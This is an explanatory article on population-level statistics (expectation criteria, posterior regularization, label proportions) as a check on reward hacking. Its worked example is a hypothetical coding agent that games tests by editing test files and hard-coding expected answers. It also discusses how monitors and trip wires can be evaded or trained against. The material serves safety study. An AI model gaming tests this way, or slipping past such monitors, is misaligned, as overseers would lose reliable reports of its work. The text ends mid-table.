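# Population-level statistical constraints as a check on reward gaming

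## What does it mean to supervise a learner with statistics about many outputs?

Most machine-learning systems learn from judgements about single outputs. A person labels one photograph, or a program marks one answer right or wrong, and the learning algorithm adjusts the system a little. Population-level supervision starts from facts about many outputs, such as that roughly a third of these emails are spam, or that few of these code changes should touch a test file. Nobody has to say which emails or which changes. In the 2000s, researchers in machine learning and language processing developed several ways to learn from limited supervision of this sort, under the names generalized expectation criteria, posterior regularization and distant supervision, because labels were expensive and rough general knowledge was easy to get.

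Statistics about many outputs also interest AI safety researchers because a system that has learned to cheat on its score may produce an odd mix of outputs. Counting some feature across the whole mix might expose the cheating when nobody has time to review the outputs one by one. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on which feature is counted.

### Where the proposal comes from

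The link to safety goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. One of the paper's five problems is scalable oversight, which is how to train a system when the real goal takes too much effort to check often. In the paper's example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot would like to maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. No user will do that for every training example, so the designers use an easier check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can score well on this check by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

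Most of the discussion concerns agents that see their true reward only occasionally. One paragraph covers aggregate information, under the label of distant supervision. Amodei and colleagues suggest that instead of evaluating a small fraction of a system's decisions, people could provide useful information about the decisions "in the aggregate", or noisy hints about the correct evaluations. They cite generalized expectation criteria, which let a user tell a language system, for example, that sentences contain at least one noun on average, and DeepDive, a system that builds databases from text.

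These two precedents share a name but differ in whether they label individual sentences. *Incremental Knowledge Base Construction Using DeepDive* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the system with a rule that takes an incomplete list of married couples and marks every sentence mentioning both spouses as evidence of a marriage, though some of those sentences will be about something else. Each label the rule produces still applies to one particular sentence, whereas the noun statistic can't be assigned to any single sentence.

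A statistic can also be the output of supervision rather than its input. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask specialists only whether the option in their own field is the right answer to a multiple-choice question. People still label item by item, but often the label is only a weak one, "not this one", and a formula turns many such labels into an estimate of overall accuracy. With four options, a model that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%, provided the rejected option is a random pick among the wrong ones.

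In 2016, Amodei and colleagues left the extension to agents as an open problem, noting that with agents, feedback is "more interactive and i.i.d. assumptions may be violated". The abbreviation stands for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that no example affects another and all come from the same source. A fixed set of sentences comes close enough, since tagging one sentence leaves the next unchanged. But an agent's actions partly determine what it encounters next. If a coding agent weakens a test while fixing one bug, every later change to that project is checked against the weakened test. And if its owners move it from small fixes to redesigns, it may need to edit tests more often for good reasons, so the average rate of test edits from the old work becomes the wrong target for the new.

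"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not propose population statistics as a remedy for reward gaming; its section on that problem lists ten other approaches. Statistics are relevant as a form of oversight, because a thorough reviewer might recognise the cheating, and a statistic partly substitutes for that reviewer with less effort.

### A coding agent and its reward

This example uses a hypothetical coding agent and invented numbers. The agent is a language model that receives a programming task, edits a software project's files and returns the change. It earns a reward when the visible tests pass, meaning those it can open and read. Among the human-written changes that the project accepted, 5% edit a test file, all for good reason (the task may change the behaviour that an old test checks). After training with no further constraint, the agent's outputs divide as follows.

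| What the output does | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| Edits a test file, always to make the tests pass | 20% |
| Hard-codes the expected answers in the source code | 20% |
| Attempts the task honestly | 60% |

Hard-coding means writing code that returns a test's expected answer without computing it. For example, if a test supplies 7 and expects its factorial, 5040, the agent writes a line that returns 5040 whenever the input is 7.

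A **policy** is the trained model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. On an easy bug report, the agent might write an honest fix with probability 0.9 and edit the test with probability 0.1. On a hard one, those probabilities might be reversed. The percentages in the table are averages over all the agent's tasks.

The **proxy reward** is the score that training maximizes, here 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they fail. The **true objective** is what the designers want, which is code that does what the user asked for. Checking this for a single change might take an experienced reviewer an hour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen language models, stresses that tests only approximate this objective, because nobody can measure intent directly and users often cannot specify it in advance.

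**Reward gaming** is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective, as the agent does in 40% of its outputs. Most papers call it reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward gaming" among several near-synonyms. Formal definitions compare whole policies, not outputs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In its example, a household robot has three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner, but earns reward only for the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, by 1 to 0, while the true reward ranks it below, by 1 to 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomized policy is allowed, such reversals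 are unavoidable unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score. So practically any test suite can be gamed in principle, but this result does not predict how much gaming a given training run will produce.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which hacking occurs only when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that definition, the coding agent might not be hacking. If the original model solved fewer tasks properly than the trained one does, true performance has gone up, even though 40% of the outputs are fake. The looser definition is more useful for monitoring outputs.

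The supervisor also needs a rule for classifying a single output. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tells an AI judge to count both of the agent's tricks as hacks: writing code that recognises particular test inputs and returns stored answers, and modifying, disabling or bypassing the tests. An ordinary implementation counts as honest even if it is wrong. The agent in that experiment was told not to edit the test file. Where edits are sometimes legitimate, an edit is only a rough sign of gaming. Even under a no-edit policy, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counted as hacking some runs in which the model changed the test infrastructure but still produced a correct answer.

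The invented rates are plausible. An automated review of training runs in *The Verification Horizon* found tampering with the test oracle (the part of a test that fixes the right answer) in 3.69% of runs and overfitting to visible tests in 30.00%. The invented agent tampers more and hard-codes less, and its shortcuts succeed more often. Real runs with oracle tampering passed 47.29% of the time and those with overfitting 51.62%, compared with 59.99% for all runs. The Qwen team attributes these lower pass rates to its earlier hardening of the environments, though shortcuts may also be more common on tasks that are hard anyway.

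### From one output to an average

A **constraint feature** (φ) is a function of one output whose average over many outputs someone constrains or monitors. The term comes from *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010), whose running example is software that labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, with φ counting the verbs. For the coding agent, φ is 1 if a change edits a test file and 0 if it does not. The approach is appealing because a short script can compute φ from the list of changed files, which takes less work than having a reviewer decide whether the edit was justified.

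An **aggregate statistic** is a number, or a set of numbers such as a histogram, computed from many outputs. If 200 of 1,000 changes edit a test file, the average of φ is 0.20. This sample average estimates the expectation E[φ], which weights each possible output by its probability under the policy. Hard-coded outputs have φ = 0, as honest ones do, so this statistic detects only half of the agent's gaming.

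An **expectation constraint** requires the average of a constraint feature to equal, or not to exceed, a target value b. For the agent, the natural constraint is E[φ] ≤ 0.05, with the target taken from the human work. People often know such figures even when they can't label many examples. *Generalized Expectation Criteria* (McCallum, Mann and Druck, 2007) gives the example of an expert who expects at least 70% of documents containing "ice" to be about ice hockey rather than baseball.

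The constraint limits the average without restricting any single output. Ganchev and colleagues point out that a model that must assign at least one verb per sentence in expectation can still give some probability to a labelling with no verb. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, distinguish "pointwise" constraints, which every output must meet, from "distributional" ones, which only the collection can meet. For example, a text generator might have to write about sports every time, which is a pointwise constraint, and mention a female character half of the time, which is a distributional constraint that no single text can meet.

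Applying the average to each case would be a mistake. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, note that a classifier that matched the overall class proportions on every item would assign everything to the majority class. The coding agent has a similar problem if about 5% of tasks need a test edit and it has a 5% chance of editing the tests on every task. About 95% of its edits would be on tasks that need none, and the tasks that do need one would nearly always go without. A 5% average over all tasks allows the agent to edit tests only where needed, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

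**KL divergence** measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the two distributions agree. Reduce each output to the single question of whether it edits a test file, and the trained agent (20% yes) departs from human work (5% yes) by 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95), or about 0.14 nats. The order matters: swapping the two gives about 0.09. In practice the comparison is usually with a **reference model**, the trusted model from which training starts. The standard training objective that Wang and colleagues describe subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, which discourages the policy from drifting far.

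### Training signal or alarm

A team that knows the 5% figure can use it as a training signal, so that the policy loses reward when its rate of test edits rises above 5%. Or the team can keep the figure out of training and use it as an alarm, computing the rate on batches of outputs and having an engineer investigate when the rate reaches 20%.

The 2016 paper proposes its own alarm, the "trip wire". Designers deliberately leave a plausible weakness in the system, monitor it, and stop the agent if it exploits the weakness. Amodei and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent alarm. The researchers planted known biases in an AI judge so that they could directly observe the onset of gaming,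 the training step at which it begins to spread. They then used a detector that doesn't affect the training run to locate that onset from the training logs.

*The Verification Horizon* gives an example of the other use, in which a detector operates inside the training loop. A monitor checked each run for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online, and training penalized the runs it flagged. The penalty applied to each run separately, so it was not a constraint on an average. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of flagged runs fell from 37.76% to 1.31%. The share that passed the tests without a flag, which is the best available estimate of real success, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate, which is the proxy and includes flagged passes, fell from about 69% to 61%. The same monitor was used for both the penalty and the measurement, so a shortcut outside its list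 of patterns would count as clean. To address this, the team kept reviewing new runs and extending the list.

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) uses a calculation to show why selecting models with a test and training against that test need separate treatment. Suppose 10% of the models that a lab might train are aligned, and a test passes 90% of the aligned ones and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. A lab that trains models, discards those that fail and keeps the first that passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Suppose instead that the lab penalizes failure during training, and that a tiny adjustment is enough to make any failing model pass. Training will probably find that adjustment, in which case every model passes and the chance of getting an aligned one stays near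 10%. The same argument applies to aggregate statistics, because checking a rate computed over thousands of outputs is also a test that a whole policy passes or fails.

The post concedes that the 50% depends on generous assumptions. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass the test only twice as often as the others, the first model to pass has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that a lab's ideas for alignment are likely to succeed or fail together, which would make drawing again less useful. The uses are also harder to separate than the calculation suggests, because real teams do not draw models at random. They look at how the last attempt scored and choose the next one accordingly. A team that sees the 20% figure, repairs the reward and retrains once has used the statistic as an alarm. If it repeats this fifty times and keeps the run with the fewest test edits, it has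 gone much of the way toward training on the statistic.

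## How do generalized expectation criteria train a model from a known proportion?

Suppose the team behind the coding agent wants a classifier that predicts from a task description whether the task needs a test edit. The team has 1,000 descriptions but has labelled only a few, and it knows from the human work that about 5% of tasks need an edit. Ordinary training can use the few labels but not the 5% figure.

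A **generalized expectation criterion** makes room for it. It is an extra term in the training objective that scores the model's average prediction over unlabelled examples:

G(θ) = S( E_U[ E_p(y|x;θ)[ φ(x, y) ] ] ).

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The inner expectation averages the constraint feature φ over the possible labels y of one input x, using the model's own probabilities. The outer expectation averages over the set U of unlabelled inputs. S turns the result into a score, and training adjusts θ to raise it. Mann and McCallum introduced the method in 2007 as "expectation regularization" and gave a fuller account in 2010. S can take different forms, and McCallum and colleagues mention distances to a target value and hinge-shaped penalties. A hinge-shaped penalty could start only when the average passes a limit, so it would suit a cap such as E[φ] ≤ 0.05.

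### The objective and its gradient

**Label regularization** is the special case in which the known fact is how common each label is. Training maximizes

O(θ) = Σ log p(y|x; θ) − Σ θₖ²/2σ² − λ KL(b‖p̄).

The first sum runs over the labelled examples and rewards the model for giving their labels high probability. The second keeps the weights small. In the last term, b is the list of target shares, p̄ is the model's average prediction over the unlabelled examples, and λ sets how strongly the term penalizes a mismatch between the two. Mann and McCallum set λ to ten times the number of labelled examples and did not tune it for each dataset. If the classifier predicts an edit for 20% of tasks on average, against a target of 5%, the divergence is about 0.09 nats.

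With two labels the gradient has a simple form. Write b for the target share of "needs an edit", q for the model's current average and pᵢ for its prediction on task i. The divergence term pushes the log-odds of task i, ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), in proportion to

(b − q)/(q(1 − q)) × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first factor is the same for every task, here about −0.94, so it pushes every prediction down. The second factor is 0.25 for a task at pᵢ = 0.5 and about 0.02 for a task at 0.02 or 0.98, so the push is about 13 times as strong for undecided tasks as for nearly settled ones. Mann and McCallum's basic model is a logistic regression, which computes its scores from weighted features such as the words in a description. The push changes the weights of these features. A word that appears in many undecided tasks loses weight, which also shifts the prediction for every other task containing it, while the labelled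 examples hold some of the weights in place.

Druck, Mann and McCallum (2007) show in *Reducing Annotation Effort using Generalized Expectation Criteria* that the gradient vanishes once the model's average equals the target. The term then scores a model that picks the right 5% of tasks the same as one that picks the wrong 5%. McCallum and colleagues acknowledge that in most of their experiments the criteria alone leave many settings of the weights equally good, so they combine them with other objectives.

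### Accuracy with few labels

In one test, Mann and McCallum used SecStr, a benchmark for predicting the local structure of proteins, with two classes and 83,000 unlabelled examples. They compared label regularization with supervised training of the same model and with entropy regularization, which rewards the model for making confident predictions on the unlabelled data.

| Labelled examples | Supervised only | Label regularization | Entropy regularization |
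|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.42% | 57.08% | 49.40% |
| 100 | 56.74% | 58.51% | 54.45% |
| 1,000 | 65.43% | 65.44% | 58.28% |

With two labels and the proportion, the model did slightly better than with a hundred labels and no proportion. By 1,000 labels the benefit had gone, but the proportion did no harm, whereas entropy regularization lowered accuracy by seven points. For a two-class problem, 57% accuracy is still weak, and the researchers had computed the target proportion from the true labels of the whole dataset. A user who had to guess the proportion would do worse, by an amount that depends on the guess.

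Mann and McCallum tested the effect of inaccurate proportions on a task where the model decides which words in news text belong to names, and what kind of name. One class covers 84% of the words. They made the target increasingly wrong by blending the true proportions with a uniform distribution. Accuracy hardly changed when the target for the largest class was 80%, and fell only slightly at 61%. This is encouraging, but blending toward uniform never changes the order of the classes by size, so the test does not cover a user who is mistaken about which class is most common.

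They also estimated the proportions from samples. On the same task, samples larger than 1,000 labelled words did not improve accuracy. Labelling words by part of speech, with 44 classes, was harder, and accuracy was still rising slowly at 1,000 words.

Proportions estimated from a small labelled sample can help very little. In an experiment on splitting bibliographic citations into 13 fields, such as author, title and date, a supervised sequence model trained on one labelled citation scored 24.9%. Adding accurate proportions raised this to 37.3%, but adding proportions estimated from that one citation raised it only to 25.5%, so most of the gain came from outside knowledge. With 100 labelled citations, the model with accurate proportions scored 72.0%, slightly below the supervised model's 72.7%.

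### Labelling words instead of documents

A proportion can also describe only part of the data, such as the expected share of baseball messages among those containing "pitcher". Druck and colleagues call a word linked to a class in this way a **labelled feature** and turn it into a criterion. For example, the probability of baseball that the model assigns to messages containing "pitcher" should average 0.9. Each labelled word adds one such term to the training objective, and the method needs no labelled documents.

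The method is more accurate when it also learns weights for words that nobody labelled. On medical and space messages, the full method reached 97% accuracy, but when Druck and colleagues let training adjust only the weights of the 100 labelled words, accuracy was 82%. On baseball against hockey, the figures were 95% and 82%. Unlabelled words gain weight because they occur alongside labelled ones. These runs used true labels to select the words and their classes, so they show what the method can do with well-chosen words. On a 20-topic version with 1,000 labelled words, however, the full method scored 54%, while a simpler method, which let the words vote on a label for each document and then trained on those labels, scored 57%.

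For a more realistic comparison, Druck and colleagues timed three people as they labelled 100 words and then 100 documents for each of three two-topic tasks. Labelling words was 3.7 times faster on average, and the resulting models were 1.0 percentage point more accurate. The gap was wider early on. In telling IBM messages from Mac messages, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. The order favoured the documents, because participants had already practised on the words. But the averages leave out several other participants who knew too little about the topics to finish either job. The result therefore holds for people who know their subject, who are also the people likely to know a proportion.

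### Right on average and the same for every example

Mann and McCallum found that label regularization occasionally produced a model that predicted the class proportions for every example, although the method only requires the average prediction to match them. Suppose three classes have shares of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. A model can ignore its input and assign those probabilities to every example. The average is then exactly right, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. But the first class is always the most probable, so every example gets its label, and half of those labels are wrong.

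This **degenerate solution** is an early case of a learner meeting an aggregate target without learning to tell the examples apart. It involves no strategy. A model that gives every example the same uncertain prediction can produce the same averages as one that sorts the examples, and it can be easier to reach in training.

Counting each example's most probable label would reveal the problem, since the first class would be chosen 100% of the time instead of 50%. But the count stays constant under tiny changes to the weights and then jumps, so gradient methods cannot use it. Mann and McCallum sharpened the predictions by dividing the model's scores by a **temperature** T below 1 before converting them into probabilities. For problems with several classes they used T = 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results, turning 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 into roughly 0.973,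 0.027 and 0.000006. If every example gets these sharpened probabilities, the average is far from the target and the divergence rises from zero to about 2.1 nats.

Sharpening makes the empty answer harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. A model that gave every example the probabilities 0.351, 0.338 and 0.311 would still satisfy the constraint, because sharpening would turn them into 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. Small differences between examples can easily upset this balance, since sharpening magnifies them tenfold in the scores, and the labelled examples also pull the model away from it. Mann and McCallum found that sharpening worked well in practice without fine-tuning of T. For two-class problems they left T at 1, which means no sharpening.

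### Learning from label proportions

When more proportions are known, a model has fewer ways to match them without learning anything useful. In **learning from label proportions**, the training examples come in groups called bags, and the model must learn to label individual examples from the examples themselves and the proportion of each label in each bag. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes the case that has revived interest in the problem. Privacy rules in browsers such as Safari and Firefox let advertisers learn how many purchases followed a group of ad clicks, but not which clicks led to them, and the advertisers still want a prediction for each click.

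We can infer little about individual members from a single bag's proportion. If a reviewer reports that 4 of 10 changes by the coding agent game the tests, there are 210 ways to choose the four. Suppose a script can detect which changes edit a test file, and the chance that a change games the tests depends only on whether it does. A second bag can then help a great deal if it has a different mix of changes that edit a test file and changes that don't.

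| | Edit a test file | Leave tests alone | Reported as gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Bag 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 of 10 |

Let a be the share of gamed changes among those that edit tests, and c the share among the rest. The bags give two equations, 2a + 8c = 4 and 6a + 4c = 7, whose only solution is a = 1 and c = 0.25. So all eight test edits are gamed, and we can label each of them from the reviewer's totals alone. A quarter of the changes that leave tests alone are hard-coded, but identifying which ones would take another visible feature, such as a long list of constants in the code.

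If bag 2 had the same mix as bag 1 and the same result, 4 of 10, the second equation would repeat the first. The true answer would fit, but so would a = 0 and c = 0.5, under which every test edit is innocent. No number of additional bags with that mix could distinguish the two answers.

Bags drawn at random fall between these cases, because their mixes differ a little by chance. In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) work out how many examples a learner needs to choose between two models from such bags. If the models predict different overall totals, adding up the labels may be enough. If they predict the same total, as the two explanations above do for the agent's usual mix, the learner has to check bag by bag whether batches with more test edits also contain more gaming. The number of examples needed then grows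 in proportion to the bag size, so a bag of 100 examples may be about as informative as one labelled example. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. Earlier guarantees grew with the square or the cube of the bag size. Applebaum and colleagues extend the linear growth to many more ways of measuring error and to problems with several classes.

In their experiments, the older approach of proportion matching, which is essentially label regularization applied to each bag, had the lowest error on small bags. Their own method, which estimates the ordinary training loss without systematic error, was usually better on large bags. With 2,048 examples per bag, no method learned anything useful on the four standard datasets.

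On images, the results depend heavily on the number of classes. *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second step to proportion matching. An algorithm finds the most probable assignment of labels that reproduces the bag's shares exactly, and the model then trains on those labels where it is confident enough. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 95.97% with bags of 16 and 94.47% with bags of 128, against 96.05% with every label known. On MiniImageNet, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 66.90% with bags of 16 to 19.01% with bags of 128, against 73.95% with every label known. With 100 classes, a bag of 128 holds just over one image per class on average, and random bags have very similar proportions.

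A known proportion gives a model slightly more to match than an average. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares pairs, triples and larger groups of examples within a bag. If 8 of 16 examples belong to a class, two different examples drawn at random both belong to it with probability (8 × 7)/(16 × 15), or 0.233. A model that answers 0.5 for every example matches the average perfectly but implies 0.25 for the pair, so the pair statistic reveals this uninformative answer. The gap shrinks to 0.002 in a bag of 128. The paper proves that matching more of these statistics can only narrow the set of best solutions, without excluding the ideal classifier. On CIFAR-10 with random bags of 128, matching these statistics raised accuracy from 60.02% for proportion matching to 66.74%.

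That figure is not comparable with the much higher 94.47% above, which comes from a different paper. ROT, an older method that appears in both papers, scores 92.23% in one and 35.03% in the other on the same dataset and bag size, so the training set-up evidently has a large effect.

Real bags are seldom random, which can raise or lower accuracy. When Ma, Wang and colleagues grouped similar CIFAR-10 images into bags of 128, the accuracy of proportion matching rose from 60.02% to 72.94%, as one would expect if the bags now differed more from each other. The method of Applebaum and colleagues, whose guarantees assume random bags, predicted only a single class. In a test on blood cells grouped by patient, the same method labelled 66.33% of the cells correctly, but only 14.16% when each of the 13 cell types counted equally. Moment matching reached 93.93% and 70.73%. Those figures are somewhat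 inflated for every method in the test, because the researchers picked each run's best version by its score on the test data.

Grouping by patient also makes it less safe to assume, as the two-bag calculation does, that a label depends on the example and not on its bag. Ma, Wang and colleagues note that cells from one donor may share unobserved causes, and they leave a guarantee for such cases to future work. In the coding agent example, suppose bag 2 came from a project where the agent never hard-codes answers, so that only the bag's 6 test edits were gamed. The same equations would then give a = 0.8 and c = 0.3, so a fifth of the test edits would be counted as not gamed when all of them were.

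## How does posterior regularization impose a constraint that holds only on average?

Generalized expectation scores the model's average prediction and adjusts the weights until that average matches the target. **Posterior regularization** first finds the smallest change to the model's current predictions that would satisfy the constraint, then trains the model toward the changed predictions.

Ganchev and colleagues designed posterior regularization for models with hidden labels, such as a part-of-speech tagger trained on many sentences but few or no correct tags. "Posterior" refers to the model's probabilities for the hidden tags, given the words. Their tagger is a hidden Markov model, in which each tag depends only on the previous tag and each word only on its own tag. Ordinary training picks the weights that make the sentences most probable, which doesn't ensure that the hidden states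 correspond to verbs and nouns. So the researchers add the general knowledge that every sentence should have at least one verb.

### From the constraint to the exponential tilt

The constraint defines a set Q of acceptable distributions over labellings:

Q = { q : E_q[φ(X, Y)] ≤ b }.

Here X stands for the sentences and Y for a complete assignment of tags to them. Because the formula sets an upper limit, φ is minus the number of verbs in a sentence and b is −1. The penalty is the distance from the model's posterior p to the nearest member of Q,

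KL(Q‖p) = min over q in Q of KL(q‖p),

and training maximizes L(θ) − KL(Q‖p), where L(θ) is the log-probability of the sentences under the weights θ. The model itself may stay outside Q if that explains the sentences much better.

Finding the nearest q directly looks hopeless, since a 20-word sentence with 17 possible tags has more than 10²⁴ labellings, each with its own probability to choose. The standard remedy is to attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint (a new quantity, not the penalty weight of label regularization) and set the derivative for each q(Y) to zero:

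ln q(Y) − ln p(Y|X) + λφ(X, Y) + constant = 0.

Solving for q gives

q(Y) = p(Y|X) exp(−λφ(X, Y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. This reweighting is called an **exponential tilt**. The only unknown left is λ, which maximizes −bλ − ln Z(λ). This is the dual problem, and it has one variable per constraint instead of one per labelling. Its slope is E_q[φ] − b, so a computer raises λ while the tilted average is above the limit and stops when the two agree. If p already satisfies the constraint, λ stays at zero and nothing changes.

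Suppose the tagger gives a sentence a 40% chance of having no verb, 50% of having one and 10% of having two. The expected number of verbs is 0.7, which is too few. The tilt multiplies the probability of a labelling by the same factor for every verb in it, and here a factor of 2 (λ = 0.69) meets the constraint. The weights become 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4, and dividing them by their total of 1.8 gives probabilities of 22%, 56% and 22%. The expected number of verbs is now exactly one. But the sentence still has a 22% chance of having no verb, as Ganchev and colleagues warned could happen, balanced by an equal chance of having two.

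This weaker guarantee is used because it takes much less computation to enforce. Forbidding verbless labellings outright would require tracking, at every word, whether a verb occurs anywhere else in the sentence, but in a hidden Markov model each tag depends directly only on the previous one. The tilt's factor splits into one piece per word, so the tilted distribution is another chain of the same kind and the usual algorithms still apply. This works only if the constraint feature is a sum of pieces the model already handles.

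### The tilt on the coding agent

The coding agent edits a test file in 20% of its outputs, and the team wants to lower that to 5%. Since φ is 1 only for outputs that edit a test file, the tilt multiplies the probability of each such output by exp(−λ) before rescaling.

1. The current odds of a test edit are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
2. The target odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526.
3. The odds must shrink by a factor of 0.0526/0.25 = 0.2105, so exp(−λ) = 0.2105 and λ = 1.56.
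4. The rescaling constant is Z = 0.20 × 0.2105 + 0.80 = 0.842.
5. The cost is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) = −0.069 + 0.163 = 0.094 nats.

| Output | Before | Factor | After dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a test file | 20% | 0.2105 | 5% |
| Hard-codes the answers | 20% | 1 | 23.75% |
| Attempts the task honestly | 60% | 1 | 71.25% |

Hard-coding goes up because the tilt treats all outputs with φ = 0 alike. It takes probability from test edits and divides it between hard-coded and honest outputs in their existing ratio of one to three. Total gaming still falls, from 40% to 28.75%. The team would prefer all the removed edits to become honest work, giving 5% test edits, 20% hard-coding and 75% honest work. That distribution also satisfies the constraint, but it lies 0.098 nats from the original, slightly further than the tilted one.

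The calculation pools all the agent's tasks. Posterior regularization takes the inputs as given, and with one constraint on the overall average it applies the same λ to each of them. Suppose seven tasks in eight are easy, with a 10% chance of a test edit, and one in eight is hard, with a 90% chance. The overall rate is again 20%. Bringing it down to 5% now requires a λ of about 2.80 and a KL divergence of about 0.18 nats per task. Test edits fall to 0.7% on the easy tasks and 35% on the hard ones. The remaining edits are concentrated on the tasks where the agent was already most likely to make them, which may not be the tasks where they are warranted.

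### Alternating projection and training

The full algorithm is a modified form of expectation maximization (EM), the usual way to train models with hidden labels. EM alternates between computing the posterior over the labels and refitting the weights to it. Posterior regularization inserts a projection:

- **Projection.** Hold the weights fixed and compute the tilted distribution q.
- **Model update.** Hold q fixed and refit the weights, with q's probabilities as fractional labels. A word that q tags as a verb with probability 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a verb.

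Ganchev and colleagues prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next. The model update never worsens the fit to the current q, and the next projection finds a q at least as close to the new model as the previous q was. As with ordinary EM, training may still settle on a local optimum.

The learned model does not include φ or λ. Training has only moved its weights toward satisfying the constraint, so the model may miss the target on new sentences, although the researchers report that a flexible enough model usually comes close. A user who needs a closer match can project again when making predictions.

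Sometimes no distribution meets all the constraints. If every sentence must have at least one verb and one noun in expectation, a one-word sentence makes Q empty, because its single tag can't supply both. Adding slack allows some violation of the constraints. The user can either set the total allowed violation in advance or permit any violation with a penalty of σ per unit. With a single constraint, the penalty caps λ at σ. If σ = 1, the odds of a test edit can fall to no less than exp(−1) = 0.37 times their original value, so the coding agent's rate would fall from 20% to 8.4%. It would fall no further because the divergence would then increase by more than the violation penalty decreased.

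### Word alignment, parsing and tagging

Word alignment means finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Most links are one-to-one, but a standard hidden Markov model often links several words to the same partner. In *Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints*, Graça, Ganchev and Taskar (2010) report that this happened for 22% of links on English–French text, where the correct figure is 2%. Rare words are the worst affected, typically attracting four or five partners each.

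Enforcing one-to-one links exactly would require summing over all possible matchings, which is intractable. Requiring each source word to have at most one partner in expectation is easy. This constraint reduced the average entropy of the model's translation probabilities from between 2.0 and 2.6 bits to 0.6 bits, or from roughly four to six equally likely translations per word to one and a half. Training with this constraint, or with one that makes the two translation directions agree, beat the more complex IBM Model 4 in 9 of 12 comparisons. These results suggest that a constraint on averages can improve individual predictions when it targets a specific, well-understood fault.

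In another experiment, Ganchev and colleagues trained grammar parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish by copying links between words from parsed English translations. Some copied links are wrong, so they required the parser to keep, in expectation, at least 90% of the links copied for each sentence, without specifying which to drop. Accuracy was 66.9% for Bulgarian and 70.6% for Spanish, each about three points higher than when they filled in the missing links at random and trained on the result.

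Most words can take only a few part-of-speech tags ("run" is a noun or a verb, never an adjective), but EM tends to spread each word over most of the available tags. *Posterior vs. Parameter Sparsity in Latent Variable Models* (Graça, Ganchev and colleagues) added a penalty for the first time a word takes a given tag, with no penalty for later uses. The hidden states are unlabeled, so the researchers gave each one the tag it most often coincided with. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.2% on English, from 59.4% to 66.0% on Bulgarian and from 64.0% to 69.2% on Portuguese. *Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues, 2011) applied a similar penalty to pairs of linked tags in a grammar and gained an average of 6.5 points over EM across 12 languages, with gains of at least one point in nine of them.

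A rival tagger in the same comparison used a Bayesian prior that favours few words per tag. On the Portuguese text, its states came closest to the true tags in the number of words each one covered. It would therefore have ranked best on a histogram of tag frequencies, even though its states carried the least information about the correct tags of any method tested. The rival also scored higher under a stricter rule that allows each tag to name only one state, with 51.1% against 43.2%, because it put many words into a few large states and so matched large categories such as nouns.

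### Four ways to use an expected value

Three related frameworks can use the same information, a constraint feature and a target. The most general comes from *Learning from Measurements in Exponential Families*, by Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009). It treats the target b as a noisy measurement of the true total and evaluates how probable that measurement is under the model. An ordinary label also counts as a measurement. Ganchev and colleagues show that the other frameworks, including their own, are successive approximations to this one.

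In the table, p_N(b|·) is the probability of the reading b for a given true value. The amounts of computation are for one pass over a sequence of n words with K possible labels.

| Framework | Term added to the training objective | What has to match the target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | ln E_p[p_N(b\|φ)] | The actual total in each possible labelling | Intractable for almost any noise |
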